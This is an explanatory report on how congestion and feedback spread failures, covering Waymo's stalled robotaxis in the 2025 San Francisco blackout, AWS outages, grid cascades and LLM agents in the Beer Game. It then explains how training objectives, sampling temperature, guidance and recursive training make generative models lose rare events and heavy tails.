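One driverless car that stops at a junction and needs help from staff delays a few people. When hundreds stop at once, they can jam a city, because they block traffic and the staff fall behind on requests. Local congestion spreads when delay creates more work, and it can outlast its original cause if the extra work exceeds spare capacity.

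### Queues near capacity

Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of a per minute, and one server handles an average of c per minute, with some requests taking longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, if a is below c, a request spends an average of

1/(c − a)

minutes in the system, including the time it takes to handle. With c = 10, this gives:

| Arrivals per minute | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
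| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 1 |
| 8 | 30 seconds | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 minutes | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 minutes | 99 |

When arrivals rise by 19%, from 8 to 9.5, the average time quadruples. Above 10, there is no steady state, and the queue keeps growing until arrivals fall.

A hypothetical help desk for driverless cars can answer 10 requests a minute and normally gets 5. A blackout raises requests to 30 a minute for half an hour. The backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600, so the last car to ask during the surge waits an hour. Once requests fall back to 5 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 5 a minute and takes two hours to clear.

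With twice the staff, the backlog would peak at 300 and clear in 20 minutes. Ending the surge after 15 minutes would also limit the backlog to 300, though the original staff would need an hour to clear it.

### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. The slow answers added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

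In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble until about 5 p.m., when the requests began to far exceed their usual number. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes cars that were stuck in traffic or had stopped for routine reasons, as well as those stopped at dark signals.

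Workers had to retrieve Waymo cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Waymo representative had earlier told the regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. The company's emergency hotline also backed up. City staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which puts the number of remote assistants at about 70.

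Spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, 7,000 crossings come to about 20 a minute. At that rate, 70 assistants could have spent three and a half minutes on each crossing, even if every one had needed a check. Some assistants were presumably off duty or helping cars in other cities, but the problem was probably that requests came too close together, rather than the total number of crossings.

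Critics mostly blame Waymo's planning. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that developers may lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to handle, which can make delays compound. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear such a jam, because the car at the front has to move first.

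These accounts are compatible with Waymo's. The company says that it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Evidently Waymo hadn't adjusted them as the fleet grew.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", product director Chinmay Jain told city supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This reduces requests during a surge and is cheaper than hiring enough people to handle them, but the cars lose a check that was there for caution.

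The change also addresses only one reason cars request remote help. After an earthquake, cars might need help with debris, closed roads and damaged bridges at the same time. Koopman raises the earthquake case in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations. She and Koopman both want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

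### A backlog that feeds itself

The help-desk example assumes that the backlog doesn't affect how many new requests arrive. In San Francisco it probably did, since waiting cars held up others. Suppose each waiting car causes, on average, one extra request every 50 minutes. With q cars waiting after the blackout, 5 + q/50 requests arrive each minute, and the desk can answer 10. Arrivals match capacity when q is 250. A smaller backlog shrinks, but a larger one keeps growing even though the lights are back on.

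With this feedback, a surge of 10 minutes leaves a backlog of about 220. It clears in 108 minutes, compared with 40 minutes without the feedback. A surge of 12 minutes leaves about 270, and that backlog never clears unless somebody intervenes. (In practice it would stop growing once every car was stuck.)

Computer engineers call this pattern a metastable failure. Retries are the usual cause. A program that gets no reply in time sends its request again, which helps if the network dropped the message but adds to the load if the server is already overloaded.

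*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its clients wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The server recovers if its queue can hold only 35 requests, but if the queue can hold 150, the server stays overloaded for the remaining half hour of the simulation.

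The shorter queue is safer because clients wait only five seconds for a reply. A full queue of 150 requests takes about 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up on it and sent another. The server then stays busy but does almost no useful work. If every request used all its retries, the load would rise from 5 requests a second to 30. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear, so most requests that enter it get a reply in time. The server immediately rejects requests that arrive when the queue is full.

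Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a failure like this in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a fault in automated software deleted the internet address of a major database service at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October. Engineers restored it by 2:25 a.m. But a separate system that tracks the physical servers customers rent had lost contact with many of them and now tried to re-register them all. There were so many servers that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

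AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting machines to empty the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server was registered again. The delayed work then overloaded the system that sets up network connections, which didn't return to normal until 10:36 a.m. The disruption lasted over fourteen hours in total, although the original fault had lasted about two and a half.

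### Load shifted onto neighbours

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried flows through other lines. Suppose five parallel lines share a load equally and each can carry 100 units. If each is carrying 79 units, losing one line leaves about 99 on each of the other four, which is safe. If each is carrying 81, losing one leaves about 101, which is over the limit. Unless someone reduces the load, another line eventually fails, the remaining three have to carry 135 each, and they soon fail too.

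In a real grid, the load doesn't divide equally, so a nearby line can take much more than its share. The blackout of 14 August 2003 began this way. Three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees within about 40 minutes, other lines became overloaded, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

High voltage can spread through a power grid, as excess load can. In the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, generators disconnected as the voltage rose, which raised it further for those still connected.

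Dai and colleagues describe how planners guard against such cascades. They remove one component from a model of the grid, let the operator adjust, and then remove a second. In the five-line example with 79 units on each line, the operator would have to cut the total from 395 to 300 before the second failure. The method works well for the failures on the planners' list, but a storm like Elliott causes far more than two failures at once.

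Automatic protection can shift load too. During the AWS outage, health checks began to fail on working machines because their network connections weren't ready. The software took those machines out of service and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system. As a result, the software removed capacity across whole zones, and some customers' remaining machines couldn't carry the traffic. Engineers fixed this by turning off the automatic removal. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, can remove when health checks fail.

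### The bullwhip effect

In a supply chain, orders can grow from one firm to the next. Suppose that four firms each sell 100 units a week and keep two weeks' worth of stock, counting what is already on order. One week the retailer sells 110. It expects this to last, so it raises its target from 200 to 220 and orders 130, of which 110 replace what it sold and 20 build up stock. If the other firms apply the same rule to the orders they receive, the wholesaler orders 190, the distributor orders 370, and the factory makes 910.

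Each firm has tripled the increase, so 10 extra sales have become 810 extra units at the factory. If sales stay at 110 the next week, the retailer orders 110, the wholesaler orders 70, and the distributor, which now has far too much on order, orders nothing. This is the bullwhip effect, and cautious forecasting reduces it a lot. If each firm moved its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest figure, the factory would make about 138 units in the first week.

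Researchers have traced the bullwhip effect to demand forecasting, batch ordering, rationing and price changes. Croson and Donohue removed all four causes in an experiment, but participants still produced the effect, partly because they failed to count everything they had already ordered. AI ordering agents make the same mistake, according to research cited in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026).

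### AI agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each decides how much to order every week. The players cannot communicate, only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take about two weeks. The team tries to minimise the cost of holding stock and filling orders late.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, gave all four roles to language models in 2025. With good prompts, selected data and spending limits, the AI teams' costs were up to 67% lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 students. A longer study by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, raised the best saving to 80%. (David Simchi-Levi is also one of the authors with Dai,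 so these results aren't independent of the argument for assured autonomy.)

The averages hide large differences between games. The study ran each model 30 times on the same 25 weeks of demand, without any of the extra help.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
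| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on simulated games | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students', which implies the students averaged about 5,900. Its worst game therefore cost much more than a typical student game, although some student teams presumably also did far worse than average.

Long and colleagues traced the expensive games to occasional extreme orders. They compared each firm's order in a given week across the 30 games. The retailer's orders barely varied, but the variance grew at each step towards the factory and as the weeks went by. It grew in the same way when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so changing demand can't have been the cause. An extreme order early in the game leaves a firm with too much or too little stock, which distorts its later orders and those of the other firms.

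Asking the model 10 or 100 times for each decision and taking the most common answer didn't help, because the model tends to repeat the same mistake, such as overreacting to late orders. A spending cap worked better, cutting Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. However, the same paper elsewhere reports an average saving of only 3% from a budget limit on this model, so the benefit may depend heavily on how the cap is set. A tight cap could also block a large order that a real surge in demand would justify.

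The most effective remedy was to train Qwen on simulated games, reinforcing decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The researchers conclude that local objectives fail to produce coordination, but their best results in the successful training also came from rewarding each agent for its own costs. The main difference was that all four firms shared one model, which learned from all their experience, so sharing the model may matter more than sharing the cost figures.

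Thirty games are also too few to measure the tail risk. By the formula for clean records, the true disaster rate could still be almost 10% even if none of the thirty ends in disaster.

Newer models have the same problem, at least in their smaller versions. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three of them, including GPT-6 Luna, in a similar four-firm chain. The variance of orders at the far end was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. A simple program that ordered exactly what its customer had ordered caused almost no amplification unless a fire stopped the supplier's production, and it still met all customer demand.

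The agents often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although the game had no fixed cost per order to make this worthwhile. When Amar reran GPT-6 Luna's games with the same demand and the same fire, so that only the randomness in the model's answers changed, the ratio at the supplier went from 8 to 134 in one case and from 94 to 28 in another.

### Why ordinary data reveal so little

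A system can run for years without coming near its tipping point. Under the simple queueing formula, a server with half its capacity in use takes about 14,000 years on average to build up a queue of 40 by chance. In Isaacs and colleagues' model of their server, the danger zone begins at roughly that queue length, with at least 30 more requests waiting to retry. A surge in demand can push the server into that zone within seconds.

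Ordinary data don't show how strong the feedback is either. At the imaginary help desk, only one request is in the system on average, so the feedback adds 0.02 requests a minute to the usual 5. Nobody would notice a rise of 0.4%, but the feedback determines whether the desk can recover from a 12-minute surge. Records from five power lines look much the same whether each line carries 79 units or 81. A generative model could match such records almost perfectly and never produce a collapse, because the records contain none.

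Past successes can mislead. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, and they worked for the first five hours of this one. Its crash record didn't reveal this risk because it measures collisions. If engineers know how a system works, they can calculate its tipping point without waiting for it to fail. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) is then too pessimistic in calling such failures outliers "because nothing in the past points to their possibility".

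Isaacs and colleagues look for risky settings in stages. A mathematical model identifies them in seconds, a simulation checks them in minutes, and an emulation on real cloud machines takes hours. Engineers stress-test the actual service last, because trying every combination of settings there would be impractical. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher in the emulation than in the simulation, so a calculated threshold needs a safety margin.

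### Why testing one agent is not enough

A test of a single Waymo car at a dark traffic signal would probably have gone well. The car would have stopped, requested confirmation, received a prompt answer and driven on. The wait for an answer is a fixed condition in such a test, but on 20 December it depended on how many other cars were requesting confirmation.

In a supply chain, small faults in individual agents multiply. An agent that turns a 10% rise in orders into a 14% rise looks acceptable by itself, but four such agents in a row turn the same 10% rise into a 38% rise. The agent nearest the customer can also look fine while orders further up the chain are erratic. In Amar's experiment, the models met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, including those with the most erratic upstream orders.

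Developers therefore have to test many agents together, along with the resources they share, and repeat each test many times because identical runs can end very differently. For the San Francisco blackout, that would have meant simulating several hundred cars, one help desk and streets that a stopped car could block. The least certain input would have been how often one stopped car leads another to request help, which Waymo could hardly have measured before the blackout.

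## How do common training objectives lose rare events?

A model can't learn about a collapse missing from its records, but training can also lose rare events that were recorded. How this happens depends on the objective, the formula that scores the model during training. Squared error removes rare outcomes from a forecast even when data are unlimited. Most generative objectives would reproduce them, given enough data and a flexible enough model, but errors on rare events barely change the model's score. After training, developers often make rare outcomes even less likely to appear in the model's output.

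### Squared error

Suppose a forecaster has to give a single number f for an uncertain demand Y with mean m. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + 2(m − f)E[Y − m] + (m − f)²

= Var(Y) + (m − f)²

because E[Y − m] is zero. Nothing the forecaster does can change Var(Y), so the best forecast is m.

If demand is 100 with probability 95% and 300 with probability 5%, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean, 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 300 = 110, although demand is never 110. The expected squared error is 1,900 for this forecast, 2,000 for a forecast of 100, and 38,000 for a forecast of 300.

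Whether a forecast of 110 does harm depends on how the planner uses it. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, use the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. If each unit short costs b and each unit left over costs h, the best order is the b/(b + h) quantile of demand. With b = 30 and h = 1, the best order here is 300, at roughly the 97th percentile. The average cost is 190 for an order of 300 and 294.5 for an order of 110.

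A network that receives inputs X, such as the weather and the day of the week, and minimises squared error will approximate m(X), the mean demand given those inputs. Its forecasts vary less than demand does, because

Var(Y) = Var(m(X)) + E[Var(Y | X)].

Suppose the inputs explain 80% of the variance in demand. The standard deviation of the forecasts is then √0.8, or about 89%, of the standard deviation of demand. If both are roughly normal and demand exceeds a certain level once in 1,000 hours, the forecasts exceed that level only about once in 3,600 hours.

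Uncertain timing has the same effect. If demand is sure to surge from 100 to 300 at either 6 p.m. or 8 p.m., with equal probability, the best forecast is 200 at both times. An operator with a capacity of 250 would see no problem in that forecast, although demand will exceed capacity at one of those times.

More data doesn't help, because it only brings the forecasts closer to m(X). Better inputs do, because they leave less variance unexplained.

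### Maximum likelihood

Developers train language models and many other generative models by maximum likelihood. The model gives each possible outcome x a probability q(x), and the penalty for an outcome that occurs is −ln q(x). If the true probabilities are p(x), the model's average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one by

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore gives every event its true probability, including rare ones, so maximum likelihood has no built-in bias towards ordinary outcomes.

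But the penalty for understating a rare event is tiny. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and the model gives it 1 in 10,000 and is otherwise right. The cost is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats per sample.

If ordinary demand is normal and the model's mean is off by δ standard deviations, the average loss rises by δ²/2. An error of 5% of a standard deviation raises the loss as much as understating the rare event's probability tenfold. A network with limited capacity or training time will usually reduce its loss more by improving its fit to ordinary days than by correcting its estimate of the rare event.

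The data may also contain no examples of the event. A 100-day record can miss a 1-in-100 surge, and 37% of 1,000-sample records contain no 1-in-1,000 event. The model with the highest likelihood on such a record gives the event zero probability.

However, scarce data can also make a rare event look too common. The same event appears at least twice in 26% of such records, and a model that matches one of those records will make the event at least twice as common as it really is. The frequency is right on average across many records, but an operator with only one record can't average out the error. Scarcity alone therefore makes models unreliable about rare events without making them systematically underestimate the risk.

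### Averages over the model's own samples

Some objectives turn the KL divergence around and average over outcomes drawn from the model instead of the data. This is the reverse KL divergence, D(q‖p). Suppose the true distribution has a mode (a cluster of similar outcomes) with total probability e. The model drops it completely and scales everything else up by 1/(1 − e). For every outcome that the model can produce, q/p is then 1/(1 − e), so

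D(q‖p) = −ln(1 − e),

which is about e when e is small. The table compares the two divergences for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, in thousandths of a nat.

| Probability the model gives the event | Averaged over the data, D(p‖q) | Averaged over the model's samples, D(q‖p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 in a million | 5.9 | 1.0 |
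| Zero | Infinite | 1.0 |

Both divergences penalize making the event ten times too common more than making it ten times too rare. They differ mainly when the model drops the event altogether, as the last row shows. The forward divergence, D(p‖q), is then infinite, although it grows slowly as the modeled probability approaches zero. The reverse divergence penalizes the omission by at most 0.001 nats.

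The same holds for much larger omissions. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that a model which covers only one of several separate components has a reverse divergence of −ln π, where π is that component's weight. A model that misses half of all outcomes would therefore have a divergence of only 0.69 nats. Training doesn't easily repair the omission either, because the loss is an average over the model's own output, so a component that the model never produces has no influence on it (*Data-Forcing Distillation*, 2026).

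Reverse KL is useful when samples from the target are unavailable or hard to obtain, as in some physics problems where researchers know the formula for the probabilities but can't easily sample from it. *Jeffreys Flow* (Lin, Moya and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and reverse KL for such problems. Forward KL keeps the model from missing modes, but used alone it can't produce a model better than the samples it learns from. Reverse KL corrects errors in those samples by using the known formula. Operators seldom have such a formula, so they mostly can't use this correction.

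Reverse KL also appears in distillation, in which developers train a fast "student" model to imitate a slow "teacher". Distillation matters to planners who need thousands of scenarios quickly. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five distilled image generators with their teachers on four benchmarks. The researchers drew up to 256 images per prompt and estimated the expected quality of the best image among the first k.

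If a student always succeeded on 70% of prompts and never on the rest, and its teacher succeeded half the time on every prompt, the student would lead by 70% to 50% with one image per prompt (k = 1). With eight images per prompt, the teacher would have at least one success on 99.6% of prompts, while the student would stay at 70%. The real comparisons showed a similar pattern. Every student outperformed its teacher with a single image, but in 16 of the 20 comparisons the teacher did better within 256 images.

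Wang and colleagues then distilled one teacher in three ways, with the same student architecture and training data. A loss that combined a reverse-KL-type term with an adversarial one (which rewards images that a second network can't tell from real ones) first improved coverage and later reduced it. A purely adversarial loss also left the student behind its teacher once there were many images to choose from. A third loss trained the student to follow the teacher's path from noise to image in fewer steps. That student kept its variety and stayed ahead of the teacher throughout, so the speed-up itself did not cause the other students' narrower output.

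These results show that a test that checks only one sample per case can miss the loss entirely. But they are for images, and the benchmarks measure success on prompts, so they don't show how many rare power outages a distilled scenario generator would lose. Reverse KL also doesn't always narrow a model. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), a student too far from its teacher can in theory end up more spread out than the teacher, although the paper's language-model experiments showed no such effect on average.

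### Denoising and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, and its loss is a squared error. It still produces demands of 100 or 300, rather than averages like 110, because it removes the noise in many small steps. When a reading is almost all noise, the best guess at the original demand is close to 110. When the noise has a standard deviation of only 20, a reading of 250 almost certainly started as 300, so the best guess is 300. With accurate guesses at every noise level, the steps lead from pure noise to 100 about 95% of the time and to 300 about 5% of the time.

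The network's guesses are equivalent to an estimate of the "score", which gives the direction in which the logarithm of the probability density rises fastest, and how steeply. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss as

½ E[‖s_φ(x) − s(x)‖²],

where s is the true score, s_φ is the network's estimate and the average is over x drawn from the data. A region that holds 1 in 1,000 of the data therefore supplies 1 in 1,000 of the terms. If the estimate is ten times as far off there as elsewhere, the squared error there is 100 times as large, but the total loss rises by only about 10%. Flow matching, a method for training flow-based models, weights its errors in the same way.

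A larger network may not fix this. Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025), in *Saddle-Free Guidance*, trained networks of increasing size on artificial data with 16 clusters, for which they could calculate the true score. Going from the smallest network to the largest cut the loss by a factor of 10 inside the clusters, 3 at outlying points and only 1.3 in the gaps between clusters. The outlying points were in regions with essentially no training data, so they are a harsher test than a rare event that occurs a few times in the record.

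Poor estimates in sparse regions could make a model's extreme samples too mild or implausibly severe, and the loss doesn't determine which.

Denoising is close to maximum likelihood in one respect. *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem showing that the forward KL divergence can't exceed the total score error over all noise levels plus a term for how far the fully noised data are from the distribution that sampling starts from. A network that learned the score perfectly would therefore get rare events right too, apart from any error from the second term, which is usually small.

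### Learning from rare conditions

Planners often need to generate outcomes Y for a rare condition X = x, such as the load on a grid at −25°C. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues study this problem. Few training examples have an x near this value. The function the network has to learn there may also be complicated, and complicated functions take more examples to learn.

Their method makes the function simpler where examples are scarce. First, it converts X and Y to a standard scale, on which each has the same known distribution. It then fits two simple functions, a(x) and b(x), to the more extreme examples, so that

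Z = (Y − a(X))/b(X)

has nearly the same distribution at every large x. This relies on a result from extreme value theory, which holds for many common kinds of dependence. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.4, for instance, a(x) is 0.16x and b(x) is √x on the standard scale.

Next, the researchers choose a noising process that settles into the distribution Z already has at extreme conditions. Adding noise hardly changes the distribution at those conditions, so the network has almost nothing to learn where data is very scarce. The method then generates a value of Z and reverses the conversions to get Y.

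In two tests on artificial data, the standard diffusion model missed the target distribution at extreme conditions and the new method came much closer. Another experiment generated returns for eight stocks given the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. Models were trained on 2005–2007 and tested on 2008–2009, then trained on 2017–2019 and tested on 2020–2021. In both cases, the VIX reached higher values in the test period than in the training period. The new method matched the tails better, although the evidence is mostly plots for selected stocks, and only one condition varied at a time.

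Where data are missing, the method assumes that the pattern fitted to moderately extreme cases continues in more extreme ones. This is reasonable for many quantities, but the assumption can fail near a physical limit, as it may have for the Texas temperature curve in the hottest hours.

### Temperature and guidance

Even a model that has learned the right probabilities can produce too few rare events, because developers often adjust how it draws samples. Language models have a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, a 5% chance of a surge falls to 0.28%, and a 1-in-1,000 event becomes a 1-in-a-million event.

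The reduction compounds when a model builds a scenario step by step. If a disaster requires three events in a row, each with a 10% chance, it appears in 1 scenario in 1,000 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, each chance falls to 1.2%, and the disaster appears in about 1 scenario in 550,000.

Other settings remove the tail completely. If the software keeps only the most likely outcomes that together make up 95% of the probability, a surge with a 5% probability never appears. Software that always takes the most likely next step also leaves it out. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that such methods would over-represent the most common outcomes even if the model matched the data perfectly.

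Image generators often use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of a prompt:

guided score = unprompted score + w × (prompted score − unprompted score).

With w = 1, this is the prompted score. A larger w gives images that fit the prompt better but vary less. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes this as roughly like sampling from a sharpened distribution, which suppresses the less likely modes. But *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) calls it a misconception that guided samples actually follow such a distribution.

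*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains how guidance makes rarer modes disappear. Early on, when a sample is still mostly noise, guidance pulls it harder towards a scaled-up average of all the modes. From there, it usually drifts to the dominant mode. A sample that gets close enough to a weaker mode will stay with it however strong the guidance is, but few get that close. Late in the process, guidance also pulls samples within each mode closer together. Varying the strength of guidance over time improved both quality and variety.

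In tests by Wang and colleagues, one large image generator got its best single-image results with guidance of 7. With a few images, guidance of 3.5 did better than 7, and with enough images, guidance of 1 did too. With a different generator, guidance of 3.5 did better than 1 on one benchmark at every number of images tested, so moderate guidance isn't always harmful. A planner who uses strong guidance to ask for heat waves will probably get plenty of them, but they may all look very similar.

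These default settings suit someone who asks for one picture or one answer, since that person usually wants a typical, well-made one. But a planner who uses the same settings to generate 10,000 futures and counts the disasters among them can get too low a count.

### Training on generated data

Generated scenarios can also end up in the next model's training data, for instance when a planner uses them to extend a short record. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid this "model collapse" by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes both results.

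Chance alone can eliminate a rare event when models are trained on the output of earlier models, even if no single step is biased. Suppose every training set has 1,000 samples, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its set perfectly and generates the set for the next model. A 1-in-1,000 event has a 37% chance of being missing from the first set, 53% from the second and 73% from the fifth. Once it is missing, it can't return, because each later model trains only on samples from the one before. In the chains where the event survives, it becomes more common, averaging about 3.7 per 1,000 by the fifth set.

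He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, measured this loss in medical text. They trained a language model on real radiology reports, then trained four more generations, each only on the previous generation's output. Each generation started from the same base model, so the damage must have come through the data. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in any of the sampled reports, while pneumonia and other common diagnoses remained. In a separate set of clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

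The researchers also trained a model to write reports on chest X-rays. The training images were real in every round, but from the second round on, all the training reports were generated. The rate at which the model wrote "no acute findings" when a critical finding was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

Simple measures of variety may not reveal the problem. In eye-clinic notes generated by a larger model, the number of different words more than tripled while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Mixing real data into each round reduced the damage, but generating more synthetic data did not prevent it.

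A rare category can also keep its share of a model's output while the examples in it change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real images and the previous model's output, some of it with added noise. Over a fifth of the final images still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had moved typical bags away from the centre of the category and pushed other items just inside its boundary. Similarly, a grid operator's generative model could keep producing the right number of cold snaps while the severe ones became borderline.

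Fresh data lowered the risk considerably. Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler two-dimensional test with 128 examples per round, and counted a failure if the core of the rare mode had lost more than half its share after six rounds. With 28 real examples per round, they predicted that the mode would have to make up between 6% and 7% of the real data to keep the risk of failure at 20%. With 40 real examples, between 3% and 4% would be enough. Full runs of the process agreed with both predictions, within fairly wide margins.

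Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that diffusion models trained repeatedly on partly generated data would lose some detail even if they learned perfectly. Diffusion samplers stop slightly early for numerical reasons, which leaves a little noise in every sample. This noise builds up over repeated training and damages fine structure most. If 10% of the data in each round are real and the sampler stops at time 0.01 on the paper's scale, their formula implies that repeated training eventually preserves 91% of a coarse, second-order feature of the distribution but only 49% of a fine, twentieth-order one. A single round would preserve 99% and 90%. In theory, stopping closer to the noise-free end in each successive round prevents the build-up.

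Most operators work under better conditions than those in these experiments, because meters and sensors deliver new real data every hour, and operators can label generated scenarios and keep the original record. The risk is greatest for rare events, because planners most want to generate them and they appear least often in new data.

### Do standard objectives smooth away rare structure?

Dai and colleagues are right that standard objectives reward closeness to typical cases, since each objective averages over mostly ordinary cases. They also claim that these objectives smooth away rare structures. This is true of squared error when it is used to make a single forecast, but developers train forecasters this way, not most scenario generators. Likelihood, denoising and flow matching all have the true distribution as their best solution. If models trained with them lose rare events, the cause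 is a weak incentive to learn those events, too few examples or the sampling method. Reverse KL comes closer to the claim because it penalizes a model only slightly for leaving out a rare mode, though its best solution is also the true distribution.

The best remedy depends on the cause of the loss. An operator can first set the temperature to 1 and turn guidance off, since neither change requires retraining. If the model still produces a known event too rarely, the operator can compare its samples with the training record. Sampling takes little compute, and 100,000 samples would contain about 100 cases of a 1-in-1,000 event, or about 10 if the model understates it tenfold. A shortfall of that size suggests a problem with the objective or the network, and giving rare cases more weight in training may help. If the model does match the record, a new objective won't add much, because the record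 itself may not reflect the event's true frequency, and 1,000 days of data are too few to establish the rate of a 1-in-1,000 event.

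## Can a generative model produce heavy tails at all?

The architecture of a standard neural network that starts from Gaussian noise prevents it from producing a heavy tail, even with a perfect objective and unlimited data. This limit applies only to the far end of the tail, so the network can still approximate a heavy tail over any finite range. Researchers have found several ways to weaken or remove the limit, but a model with the right tail for each variable can still get joint extremes wrong.

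### Why bounded slopes keep tails light

Most generative models turn random noise z into an output f(z). The map f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|.

The output then changes at most L times as fast as the input. Most networks are maps of this kind. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function such as max(0, x), whose slope never exceeds 1. Each layer therefore stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and L for the whole network is at most the product of these factors.

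Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz map can't turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed output. For a single Gaussian noise input Z, the proof takes two lines. Setting y = 0 in the definition gives |f(z) − f(0)| ≤ L|z|, so the output can be more than t away from f(0) only if the noise is more than t/L away from zero:

P(|f(Z) − f(0)| > t) ≤ P(|Z| > t/L).

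The right-hand side shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/(2L²)), which is faster than any exponential. With L = 10 and f(0) = 0, an output beyond 100 requires noise beyond 10, which has a probability of about 10^−23. A power law with exponent 2 gives such an output a probability of 10^−4. Adding more noise inputs doesn't make the tail heavy, because a standard inequality bounds the chance that the output is more than t from its median by 2e^(−t²/(2L²)) for any number of inputs, which is 4 × 10^−22 for t = 100 and L = 10.

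If a generator's input noise is bounded, its output is bounded too. In *Pareto GAN*, Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used uniform noise to train a generator on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails. Every output they sampled was between −15 and 15.

### Where the failure sets in

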